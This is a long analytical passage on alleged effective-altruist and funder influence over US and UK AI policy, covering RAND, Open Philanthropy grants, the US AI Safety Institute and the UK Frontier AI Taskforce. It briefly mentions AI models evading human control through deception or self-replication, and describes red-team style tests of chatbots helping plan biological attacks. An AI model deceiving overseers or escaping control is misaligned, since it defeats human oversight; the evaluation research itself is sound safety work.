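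The researcher usefully distinguishes between helping officials word a policy they have already chosen and supplying the policy. RAND stresses that officials asked for its help, but they could have asked for either kind, and "initial recommendations" sounds more like supplying policy. So RAND concedes some influence over content even in its own mild account. Claims about how much of the final wording came from RAND still rely on unnamed people.

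Later accounts left out the uncertainty. A day after Politico's article, DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) described RAND as "drafting the final documents". The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* said RAND had "heavily shaped" the order. Both relied on Politico's reporting.

RAND researcher Sella Nevo did answer under his own name. Nevo, who directed a small RAND centre on biological threats and had written about protecting model weights, told VentureBeat that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or aware of it. He thought their work might have indirectly influenced its non-security parts. Nevo was open about his ties to effective altruism. He said the movement had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably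 encountered it. This fairly explains why so many of the names overlap, but it also means that officials who wanted experienced advice had few people to ask who had no contact with the movement.

Dated drafts naming their authors would settle the matter. But under the Presidential Records Act, the public cannot request Biden's White House papers until January 2030, and confidential advice can stay closed for longer.

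### Alstott's testimony and the text of the order

On 19 September 2023, six weeks before the signing, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. The testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023), warned that without safeguards AI would eventually let a single person cause a pandemic, and made six recommendations. Cruz claims in his letter that the order "captures all six".

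| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check the identity of customers who run very large computations | Owners report clusters of roughly twice that size. No security standard. Planned rules on customers cover foreigners only | Partial |
| Developers of powerful models, perhaps those above 10²⁶ operations, protect them from theft and leaks | Developers above 10²⁶ operations report what protection they have | Same number, weaker duty |
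| Independent assessors review these models before and during training and before release, and the government could hold back unsafe ones | Developers report their own test results. Nobody can hold back a model | Weak |
| A safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | No safe harbour | None |
| Sellers of synthetic genes and of gene-making machines check who their customers are | The White House science office writes a screening framework that includes customer checks. Federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it | Close, with narrower reach |
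| Suppliers screen all synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework, with no length given | Close, with narrower reach |

Section 4 addressed five of the six subjects, but "captures" is too strong. The biggest gap is independent assessment, which Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. It was the most demanding idea on the list, and the White House either did not want it or did not think it had the legal power. If RAND did write a first draft of section 4, officials changed it before the order was signed.

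The most specific overlap is the number 10²⁶. Alstott described it as several times more than anyone had used for any earlier system. Someone who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones would look for a round number just above the largest used so far, so two people could choose this one independently. Its appearance in both texts within six weeks is still reasonable evidence that their authors were in contact, but it adds little because RAND already admits that they were.

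Much of the rest of the order had other sources. The companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 had already promised to test their models and protect the weights, as Nevo pointed out. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, told Tammy Haddad in a podcast interview that the order built on those commitments. The rules for foreign customers of cloud companies go back to an order that Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, which Biden's order cites. On gene synthesis, Biden's order told the White House science office to use existing government guidance where appropriate. RAND's influence is most plausible for the 10²⁶ threshold and the reports on computing clusters, which were in neither the July commitments nor Trump's order.

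Similar texts also cannot show who copied whom. Alstott may have persuaded the White House, or he may have publicly recommended what he knew officials were already drafting. Agreement from other experts would help rule out a single source only if they had reached their views separately, which is hard to establish in such a small field. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists three witnesses. Two of them, Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick of CSET, worked for institutions that Matheny had led and Open Philanthropy had funded. The third, Gregory Allen, came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an older Washington think tank.

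Alstott's testimony supports the charge of ideological influence less than Cruz's letter suggests. The parts of the order closest to effective altruists' particular fears concern models that evade human control through deception or replicate themselves. None of Alstott's six recommendations, which deal mainly with theft, testing and biological weapons, covers either risk. RAND staff may have proposed those passages in private, but the overlap between his public testimony and the order is not evidence that they did.

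### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in two gifts in 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* dates the first, of $5.5 million, to April. Matheny had discretion over the money and chose to spend it on a technology policy training programme and a research fund to inform policymakers about emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a second gift of $10.5 million in October, also to be spent at Matheny's discretion. It went to the same programme and fund, as well as to RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China.

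Neither grant page mentions the executive order or any specific rule for AI companies. But Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended both gifts, and Open Philanthropy filed both under potential risks from advanced AI. It clearly hoped that RAND would do more work on such risks. It did not need to ask for a policy, since it had given the money to Matheny, whose views it already knew. In its notice of the April gift, it praised his earlier work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House.

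A gift awarded in October 2023 could have paid for little or none of the work on the executive order, which Biden signed on the 30th of that month. If any of Open Philanthropy's money supported RAND's advice to the White House, it probably came from the April gift. More gifts followed, including $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The two funders' pages list six gifts totaling $32 million.

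The $16 million would be only about 3.4% of RAND's revenue for the 2025 financial year, which RAND's *How We're Funded* gives as $469.7 million, most of it from government. That share is a poor measure of influence, though, because the gifts went to a few programmes. RAND says that donors support much of the research at its centre on AI and security, and that the centre initiates this research itself. Donors' money lets RAND choose the questions it studies, whereas a government department that commissions a study chooses the question itself. The money also keeps specialists on the staff whom the White House can call.

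RAND says its research is "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" whoever sponsors it. A footnote to Alstott's testimony lists the safeguards: project screening, mandatory disclosure of conflicts, quality review, and disclosure of who funded each published study. According to the same footnote, testimony is not a research publication, and Alstott gave his opinions as his own. Drafting help for the White House is not published research either, so RAND's main protections against a funder's influence did not clearly cover the work that critics complained about. A public note of who had advised on the order, and who paid them, would have easily filled this gap.

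RAND is better than Horizon at disclosing its donors. Horizon's filing does not show who was behind its money from the National Philanthropic Trust, while RAND notes in its donor list, updated in October 2026, that Coefficient Giving recommended one of the trust's gifts.

Matheny's own tie to Anthropic was closer than any grant. Until the end of 2023 he was one of five trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake but can choose part of Anthropic's board. Tasha McCauley, who held an adjunct post at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Both companies were building the kind of model that the order covered, and RAND should have expected questions about these ties. But the reporting rules were poorly suited to protecting large companies from small ones. A start-up that trained below 10²⁶ operations and owned no very large computing cluster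 had nothing to report, while Anthropic and OpenAI would have to report as soon as they planned a model above that threshold. The order did not include the licence requirement that Sam Altman had asked for, which would have made the conflict-of-interest charge stronger.

### Ben Buchanan and the Georgetown payroll

Open Philanthropy had launched CSET under Matheny with a grant of $55 million over five years for nonpartisan analysis of security and emerging technology, according to its grant notice, which Granted AI reproduces. Buchanan directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. When Matheny joined the White House in March 2021, he brought in Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to help with AI policy. Buchanan later became the White House's special adviser on AI and now teaches at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies.

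Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on in April 2026 show that the government reimbursed Georgetown, so the claim that a donor paid this White House official is wrong. Critics could easily make that claim because Open Philanthropy funded nearly all of Georgetown's CSET.

The charge holds in some respects. The Washington Times (2022) relayed an earlier Politico investigation, which reported that money from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, covered the salaries of fellows in the White House science office. Schmidt's firm could not legally fund federal posts itself, so it gave the money to a nonprofit, the Federation of American Scientists, which could place fellows under the same Act. Anyone who knew of that arrangement had good reason to ask about Buchanan's. The answer was in a reimbursement agreement that the public did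 not see for years, and the government could have avoided much suspicion by routinely publishing such agreements.

Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024), who studied these assignments at Stanford Law School, treat them as an important response, overlooked by legal scholars, to the government's shortage of experts. Even with reimbursement, a borrowed official usually expects to return to the lender, and Buchanan's lender depended on one funder. That might make an official reluctant to offend the funder, though a tenured or well-known academic could find work elsewhere.

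The Examiner also says that Buchanan pushed for policies Anthropic supported, and gives the export controls on chips as an example. Semafor called Buchanan a key architect of those controls. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls, but the first of them dates from October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product. Anthropic's later support is weak evidence that Buchanan acted on its behalf. The Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

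Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He said he had spent his career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe, and he pointed out that Trump had used the same Act to hire AI experts. The documents support him on pay but do not cover his advice, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim that the movement's beliefs shaped it.

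### Revocation in January 2025

In April 2024 two RAND researchers, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra, warned that a new president could overturn Biden's executive order on AI and suggested that Congress consider more permanent legislation. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed another order, published in the Federal Register (2025), that directed officials to immediately review every policy, rule and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order.

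The administration's stated reason was that Biden's order had set "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI" (Fortune, 2025). This objection is to the rules' effects and would apply regardless of who had drafted them.

By May 2026 the Trump administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had thrown out, according to Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* noted that officials were discussing a formal government review of new models, among other plans. Biden's order had only asked companies for their own test results, so a government review would be closer to the independent assessment that Alstott had recommended in 2023.

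## The US AI Safety Institute: a House letter and a disputed appointment

President Biden's order left much of the work on testing AI models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In November 2023 the department set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside NIST to do that work. By March 2024, reporters had linked two complaints about the institute to effective altruism. Members of Congress doubted the quality of the research it might fund, and unnamed sources said that NIST staff were threatening to resign over a researcher the institute was about to hire.

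### What the House Science Committee asked NIST

Six members of the committee, three Republicans and three Democrats, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, on 14 December 2023. They were the chairman, Frank Lucas; the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren; and the Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees. They wanted NIST to award research money openly and hold the recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, according to their announcement, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023). They also asked for a briefing on how the institute would spend its money.

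One complaint in the letter was that NIST was planning research grants to outside organisations but had not announced a competition for them, according to VentureBeat, which cited Politico's account of the letter.

The members also complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from subject experts, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* lists the kinds of research they did not want NIST to fund, such as work that relies on invalid evaluation methods or that a company keeps secret. The members warned that good tests for language models might take years to develop and that NIST should not rush.

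A field is self-referential when its papers mostly cite one another and few outsiders check them. Its members can then share a mistake for a long time without noticing. This concern resembles the charge of ideology but is easier to investigate, because anyone can look up who reviewed a paper and whom it cites.

The letter never mentions effective altruism. It is linked to the movement through one of its examples, a 2023 RAND report on AI and biological attacks, which the members cited as research that had not been peer reviewed. Much of the press coverage started from that link. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) opened with RAND's ties to technology billionaires and effective altruists. VentureBeat later wrote that the complaint about transparency centred on a possible grant to RAND, and said in January 2024 that Politico's reporting had prompted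 it to cover the movement. Nextgov's article on the same letter mentions neither RAND nor effective altruism.

Reporters had good reason to pursue the connection, since RAND had taken Open Philanthropy's money and had advised on the order that gave NIST this work. A possible grant to RAND may also explain why the members picked that example. But the six members of Congress had asked for open competition and better research, and anyone who knew their letter only from such coverage could easily have mistaken it for an endorsement of the ideology charge.

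The signers' other actions do not suggest hostility to RAND or to the institute. Their committee had called RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, as an expert witness in June 2023 (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Ten weeks after the letter, three of the six signers (Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Lofgren) asked for an additional $10 million to establish the institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

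Critics with other priorities also cited the letter. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, did so in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024). The institute agreed with the letter that AI safety methods lacked scientific validity, and concluded that NIST should involve civil society and historically affected communities in setting standards.

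### RAND's test of AI and biological attacks

The report the members cited, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), presented what it called preliminary findings about language models, the technology behind chatbots. It found that the models could produce worrying text, but left to future research whether such text would help anyone carry out an attack. The members were right that this was a weak basis for policy, though the RAND team had not claimed that its findings were conclusive.

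RAND announced the full results on 25 January 2024, six weeks after the letter, in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). The researchers had tested models as they stood in summer 2023, so they must have planned the experiment before Congress complained. They took note of the complaint in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), where they said they hoped to help develop "quantitative metrics, test methods, and accountability tools", a phrase they credited to the committee.

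They wanted to know whether a chatbot gives would-be attackers more useful help than the internet already does. The experiment went as follows:

- The researchers wrote four fictional scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction.
- Twelve teams of three people played the attackers, three teams to a scenario. In each scenario one team had only the internet, and the other two had the internet plus one of two chatbots.
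- Every team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan. The suggested mix was a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew language models.
- Three extra teams with less relevant expertise used the chatbots in one of the scenarios, so that the researchers could see whether a chatbot helped such people more.
- Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaw) on whether the biology was feasible and whether the operation was.

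The researchers measured viability as the geometric mean of the two scores, which is the square root of their product. A plan with perfect biology (9) and a hopeless operation (1) gets √(9 × 1) = 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower score is appropriate because an attack fails if either the biology or the operation fails.

The study found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a chatbot. DailyAI reported that the chatbot teams' plans were slightly less viable and that no team produced a plan that would have worked. The models gave some troubling answers, but these generally matched information already on the internet.

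With so few teams, though, the experiment could detect only a large effect. A standard two-sided rank test comparing the four plans from one chatbot's main teams with the four internet-only plans would show a significant benefit at the 5% level only if every chatbot plan beat every internet-only plan. Pooling the two chatbots makes an effect somewhat easier to detect, but there were still only four internet-only teams. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in skill and approach between teams probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot, and they recommended using more teams next time. They did not measure how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

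RAND claimed more in its publicity than its data supported. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought it might be an overstatement to conclude that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because the study had looked only at planning. The same month, OpenAI published its own experiment with 100 participants and found slight gains that were not statistically significant.

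The study is also evidence of RAND's independence from its funder. Three months after a second gift from Open Philanthropy, which had paid for work on this kind of danger, RAND published a result that made the danger look smaller. If RAND were writing to confirm its funder's fears, it would have been more likely to bury the result or stress the troubling answers.

### Biological misuse in 2025 and 2026

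The result applied to the models of 2023. Mouton warned at the time that later models might close the gap in attackers' knowledge, and by late 2024 other RAND researchers treated the question as open. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) described work at Los Alamos National Laboratory to assess how well GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, could help people with ordinary laboratory tasks.

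New evidence in 2025 gave more reason for concern that AI could help people make biological weapons. In April a group led by the nonprofit SecureBio published a test of practical virology, on which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the expert virologists who took it. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. In June Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, writing for RAND, argued that the leading models increased the risk of biological weapons. They thought earlier assessments had relied too heavily on the idea that attackers need hands-on skills that can't be learned from text.

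None of this directly measured what a beginner could do in a laboratory. The research group Active Site tried to measure this in the summer of 2025 by randomly assigning 153 novices to do harmless laboratory tasks with or without chatbots. About 5% of the chatbot group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the central sequence of tasks. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. By 2025, models were very good at answering questions about biology, but their effect on a novice's practical work was still uncertain. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this trial is a poor guide to the ones people use now.

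At the end of 2026, the government was still working out how to measure the effect. NIST was accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI system. The House members had correctly warned that developing sound tests could take years.

Their criticism of the 2023 report also holds up, but it does not show that the danger was imaginary, since a weakly supported claim can still be true. In 2023, concern about the danger rested mostly on expert judgment and small experiments. Three years later, officials could cite much better tests, though the most direct of them had not found a clear effect.

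### The report of a staff revolt over Paul Christiano

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher with ties to effective altruism, to a senior post at the institute. It cited at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation".

Those sources were the only basis for the central claims. One of them said the department had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling anyone until that day. VentureBeat also reported, without naming a source, that the appointment came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. It did not say whether its sources worked at NIST or how many employees objected, and it quoted no employee by name. It had asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment but published before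 hearing back. The two well-placed sources may have been accurately describing a broad protest, or only the views of their own circle.

The staff reportedly objected that Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism, which prioritizes humanity's long-term future, could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. The report contains no example of a biased test or a flawed paper by Christiano.

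Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists raised a more substantial worry on the record. He said that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded", and that its scientists could understandably be apprehensive about a programme to evaluate hypothetical risks. That worry was about the institute's task and would have applied to anyone who took the job. Kaushik also called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order required.

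Christiano's training was in mathematics and computer science, so the institute would still need chemists and biologists. But few people had more experience of testing AI models. At OpenAI he had run the language model alignment team and helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it to give answers they prefer. Companies later used this method in most major chatbots. Christiano then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started a project there to test companies' models. That project became METR, one of the best-known independent evaluators.

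The headlines focused instead on Christiano's forecasts. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, quoting Ars Technica, noted that Christiano was known for predicting a 50% chance that AI development could end in "doom". In a 2023 post, Christiano put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future in that time at 46%. The second figure includes outcomes in which nearly everyone survives. Both figures are personal judgments rather than experimental results, and a measurement scientist could fairly ask what they were based on. But they are poor evidence about whether Christiano could run a sound test.

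Raimondo went ahead with the appointment, and in April 2024 the Commerce Department named Christiano head of AI safety, to design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security. At the same time it announced several colleagues, including Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist whose book *Just Giving* criticises the power of large donors in a democracy, and Mark Latonero, who had worked on technology and human rights. This mix fits poorly with the idea that the movement had taken over the institute's leadership.

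After the announcement, Ars Technica found no public statement from any NIST employee who was thinking of leaving. The department does not comment on staffing, so this does not prove that everyone stayed, but the original anonymous account remains the only evidence of a revolt.

### What each complaint could establish

The House members had questioned methods, a criticism RAND and others could answer. A researcher can rerun an experiment with more teams, and a reader who distrusts RAND can examine the scoring. Four internet-only teams is very few, regardless of Open Philanthropy's funding or the reader's view of effective altruism. NIST could likewise have answered the procedural complaint by announcing a competition.

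This kind of criticism cannot show why NIST considered a grant to RAND, or whether a small circle of acquaintances chose which dangers the government would study. Every experiment on biological weapons could be flawless even if nobody had funded one on biased hiring software. To answer those questions, a reporter would need to trace money and personal connections, as Politico did.

The objection to Christiano was about associations. These can be a good reason to look more closely, especially when a job involves judgment that outsiders cannot see, but nobody could conclude from them that any test Christiano ran was wrong. Christiano also had no obvious way to answer the objection except by renouncing friends and opinions, which a determined critic would not have believed.

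VentureBeat's report also overlooked Christiano's tie to Anthropic. Until he joined the government, he was a trustee of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, on which Matheny had also served. In August 2024 the institute signed an agreement with Anthropic that gave it early access to the company's models. A former trustee who helps to test those models has a possible conflict of interest whatever he thinks about the long-term future, and the usual remedies are recusal and open publication. That November the institute and its British counterpart published the results of a joint test of an Anthropic model, so outsiders could examine the work.

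### From AISI to CAISI and CAISSI

In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill to give the government a permanent centre for evaluating the safety of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press, but Congress did not pass it. So there was still no law establishing the institute when Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. Kelly announced her departure in February 2025. NIST's director had already left, and Fortune (2025) reported that neither body had a permanent leader.

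In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The Commerce Department made CAISI the AI industry's main point of contact in government, according to SSTI.

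The mission changed less than the name suggests. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre evaluates models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Effective altruists had pressed for tests of most of these dangers. The list does not name loss of human control, which is harder to demonstrate in advance. The centre also has duties unusual for a safety institute, such as guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. In March, NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the American economy first among the centre's focus areas.

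Obernolte, who signed the 2023 letter, became one of the centre's main defenders. In January 2026 he told a hearing that he would introduce a bill to make it permanent. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that the institute and its successor had "many of the same functions". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported a permanent centre but wanted it to concentrate on standards. Obernolte thought the centre needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

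A second dispute over an appointment followed in April 2026. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the centre, then replaced him with Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first term, while Burns was still onboarding. The department never gave a reason; an official told Mitchell only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Burns's last employer, Anthropic, was then in a public quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of its models, which is a plausible reason. Fall resigned after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

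The centre nevertheless gained more influence over companies than it had under Biden. It signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models in June 2026, the centre and the National Security Agency rejected the company's first fixes. Anthropic had to make further fixes before the models returned on 1 July, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

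By October the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that month the State Department ordered staff to use the term in emails, speeches and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. In that report, a White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

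Critics fear that the White House could now alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others think the move could bring it more prominence and money. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also said that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The halt was only partial, since by early December NIST had posted the draft on uplift and guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. But whoever runs the centre, outsiders need the results of tests on particular models to judge whether its work is sound.

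## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

Britain had a government team working on the risks of frontier AI several months before the United States did, and gave its team far more money. The team began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) that November. Shortly before the last change, The Citizens, a journalistic nonprofit, charged that technology companies and effective altruists had together set the taskforce's agenda.

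### From the white paper to the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the British government's plan for AI was mainly about growth. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), asked existing regulators to apply five principles, such as fairness and accountability, in their own sectors, and introduced no new AI law. The first of the white paper's three objectives was to drive growth and prosperity, according to the National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes AI White Paper* (2023).

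The emphasis changed over the next seven months. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) gives the sequence:

- On 24 April the government announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, to speed up British capability in AI and encourage the use of safe models.
- On 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety.
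- On 18 June the technology department named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the Taskforce's chair.
- On 7 July it disbanded the AI Council, which had advised on the growth and use of AI since 2019.
- On 7 September it put "Frontier AI" in the Taskforce's name, to acknowledge the work on risk.
- Two days later it disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had a remit to maximise the benefits of AI for society.
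- On 1 and 2 November the government held the summit at Bletchley Park and turned the Taskforce into UK AISI.

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that the two older boards had closed because the department needed to be more agile, not because it had lost interest in responsible innovation. The outside advisers with the broadest remits were gone by the autumn.

The narrowing was partly a reorganisation. The Taskforce had three jobs: safety research, finding uses for AI in public services, and strengthening British capability. UK AISI took over only the first, and the other two stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The white paper also remained government policy. A ministerial statement in September, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), reported that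 the department had set up a central team to monitor all kinds of AI risk as part of implementing the white paper.

Government spending clearly favoured the Taskforce. The department allotted £35.5 million of the Taskforce's £100 million to 2023–24, which left about £64.5 million for the following year. It promised to repeat that second sum every year until 2030 if the institute still needed it, and the AI Security Institute, as UK AISI is now called, puts its funding at £66 million a year. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said that the government's work on AI was still balanced, and the Lords committee found some programmes that supported her, including a £400,000 competition for ways to make AI fairer. The Taskforce had 250 times as much as that competition, although the government had also announced £54 million for university research on secure and trustworthy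 AI.

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI "poses significant risks", and nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, according to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). The companies' promise was voluntary. The summit's stated subject was risks that the most powerful systems create or make much worse, which excluded much of what critics wanted governments to discuss. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said in London on the summit's first day that existential threats were profound and demanded global action, but that other threats were "currently causing harm". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reads the speech as a counterpoint to Sunak's agenda. British trade unions had made a similar point in September, when the Trades Union Congress launched its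 own AI taskforce to press for laws protecting workers, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*.

### The Citizens' investigation

Politico published an article in September 2023 on how "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping Sunak's plans. In October, The Citizens published an investigation of the Taskforce's members in Byline Times, titled *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, and a longer briefing. The Citizens argued in the briefing that distant existential risks were on the summit's agenda because of "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy".

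Both versions focus on four people and treat their connections as a single network. But ties to effective altruism are relevant to the ideology charge and ties to companies to the conflict-of-interest charge, and only one of the four had substantial ties of both kinds.

| Person | Alleged tie to effective altruism | Alleged tie to technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, advisory board | Vocal supporter of the movement; adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017 | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 |
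| David Krueger, researcher | Grants from several of the movement's funders; career mentor for 80,000 Hours, a charity in the movement | None |
| Yoshua Bengio, advisory board | An Open Philanthropy grant to his institute | Google gifts to his institute; sale of his start-up to a software company |
| Matt Clifford, advisory board vice-chair | None | Two founders of DeepMind invested in his company |

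#### Paul Christiano

Most of what The Citizens reported about Christiano is sound. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, he worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy had disclosed this in its notice of the grant, which was The Citizens' source. The British government's biography of him, in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), mentions his time at OpenAI and his nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but not Open Philanthropy.

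The technology department did not answer when The Citizens asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The question was fair, because he was advising a body that would test OpenAI's models, and the department could have answered it in one line. Byline Times also raised a $5 million grant from FTX's charitable fund to Ought, a nonprofit whose board included Christiano. The grant has no bearing on what he told the British government, though it may matter to FTX customers who wanted their money back.

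A more ordinary conflict of interest got less attention. The progress report that named Christiano to the board also announced a partnership with ARC's testing project, ARC Evals. The report does not say whether the Taskforce paid ARC or whether Christiano stayed out of the decision. The department should have explained how it handled the conflict. Christiano left for the US AI Safety Institute the following spring.

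#### David Krueger

Byline Times wrote that Krueger, a Cambridge machine learning researcher, had "personally received approximately $2.3M from EA bodies". The briefing lists five grants that add up to $2.34 million. Funders' records bear on four of them:

- $250,000 from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended this sum, over four years, to Cambridge in America, a charity that collects American gifts for the university, to support Krueger's machine learning research.
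- $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for Krueger's research group. Cambridge in America was again the recipient.
- $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the movement's own funds. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) gives the purpose as computing and researchers' salaries at Krueger's new Cambridge group.
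- $1 million from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Krueger, under the University of Cambridge, in a 2022 round of grants to dozens of mostly academic researchers. It gives no individual amounts, so the $1 million may or may not have come from this round.

The $880,000 figure is $120,000 lower than the $1 million figure because the Long-Term Future Fund had arranged to get back the first $120,000 of anything the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Krueger. The match suggests that The Citizens worked from these same records, one of which names the university's charity as the recipient.

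The claim that Krueger "personally received" $2.3 million is therefore wrong for at least $1.33 million, and probably for nearly all of it. He did benefit, as any academic does who can hire students and buy computers. He also had unusual freedom in spending some of the money, since the Long-Term Future Fund attached no restrictions and noted that he might pay for students it would not have chosen.

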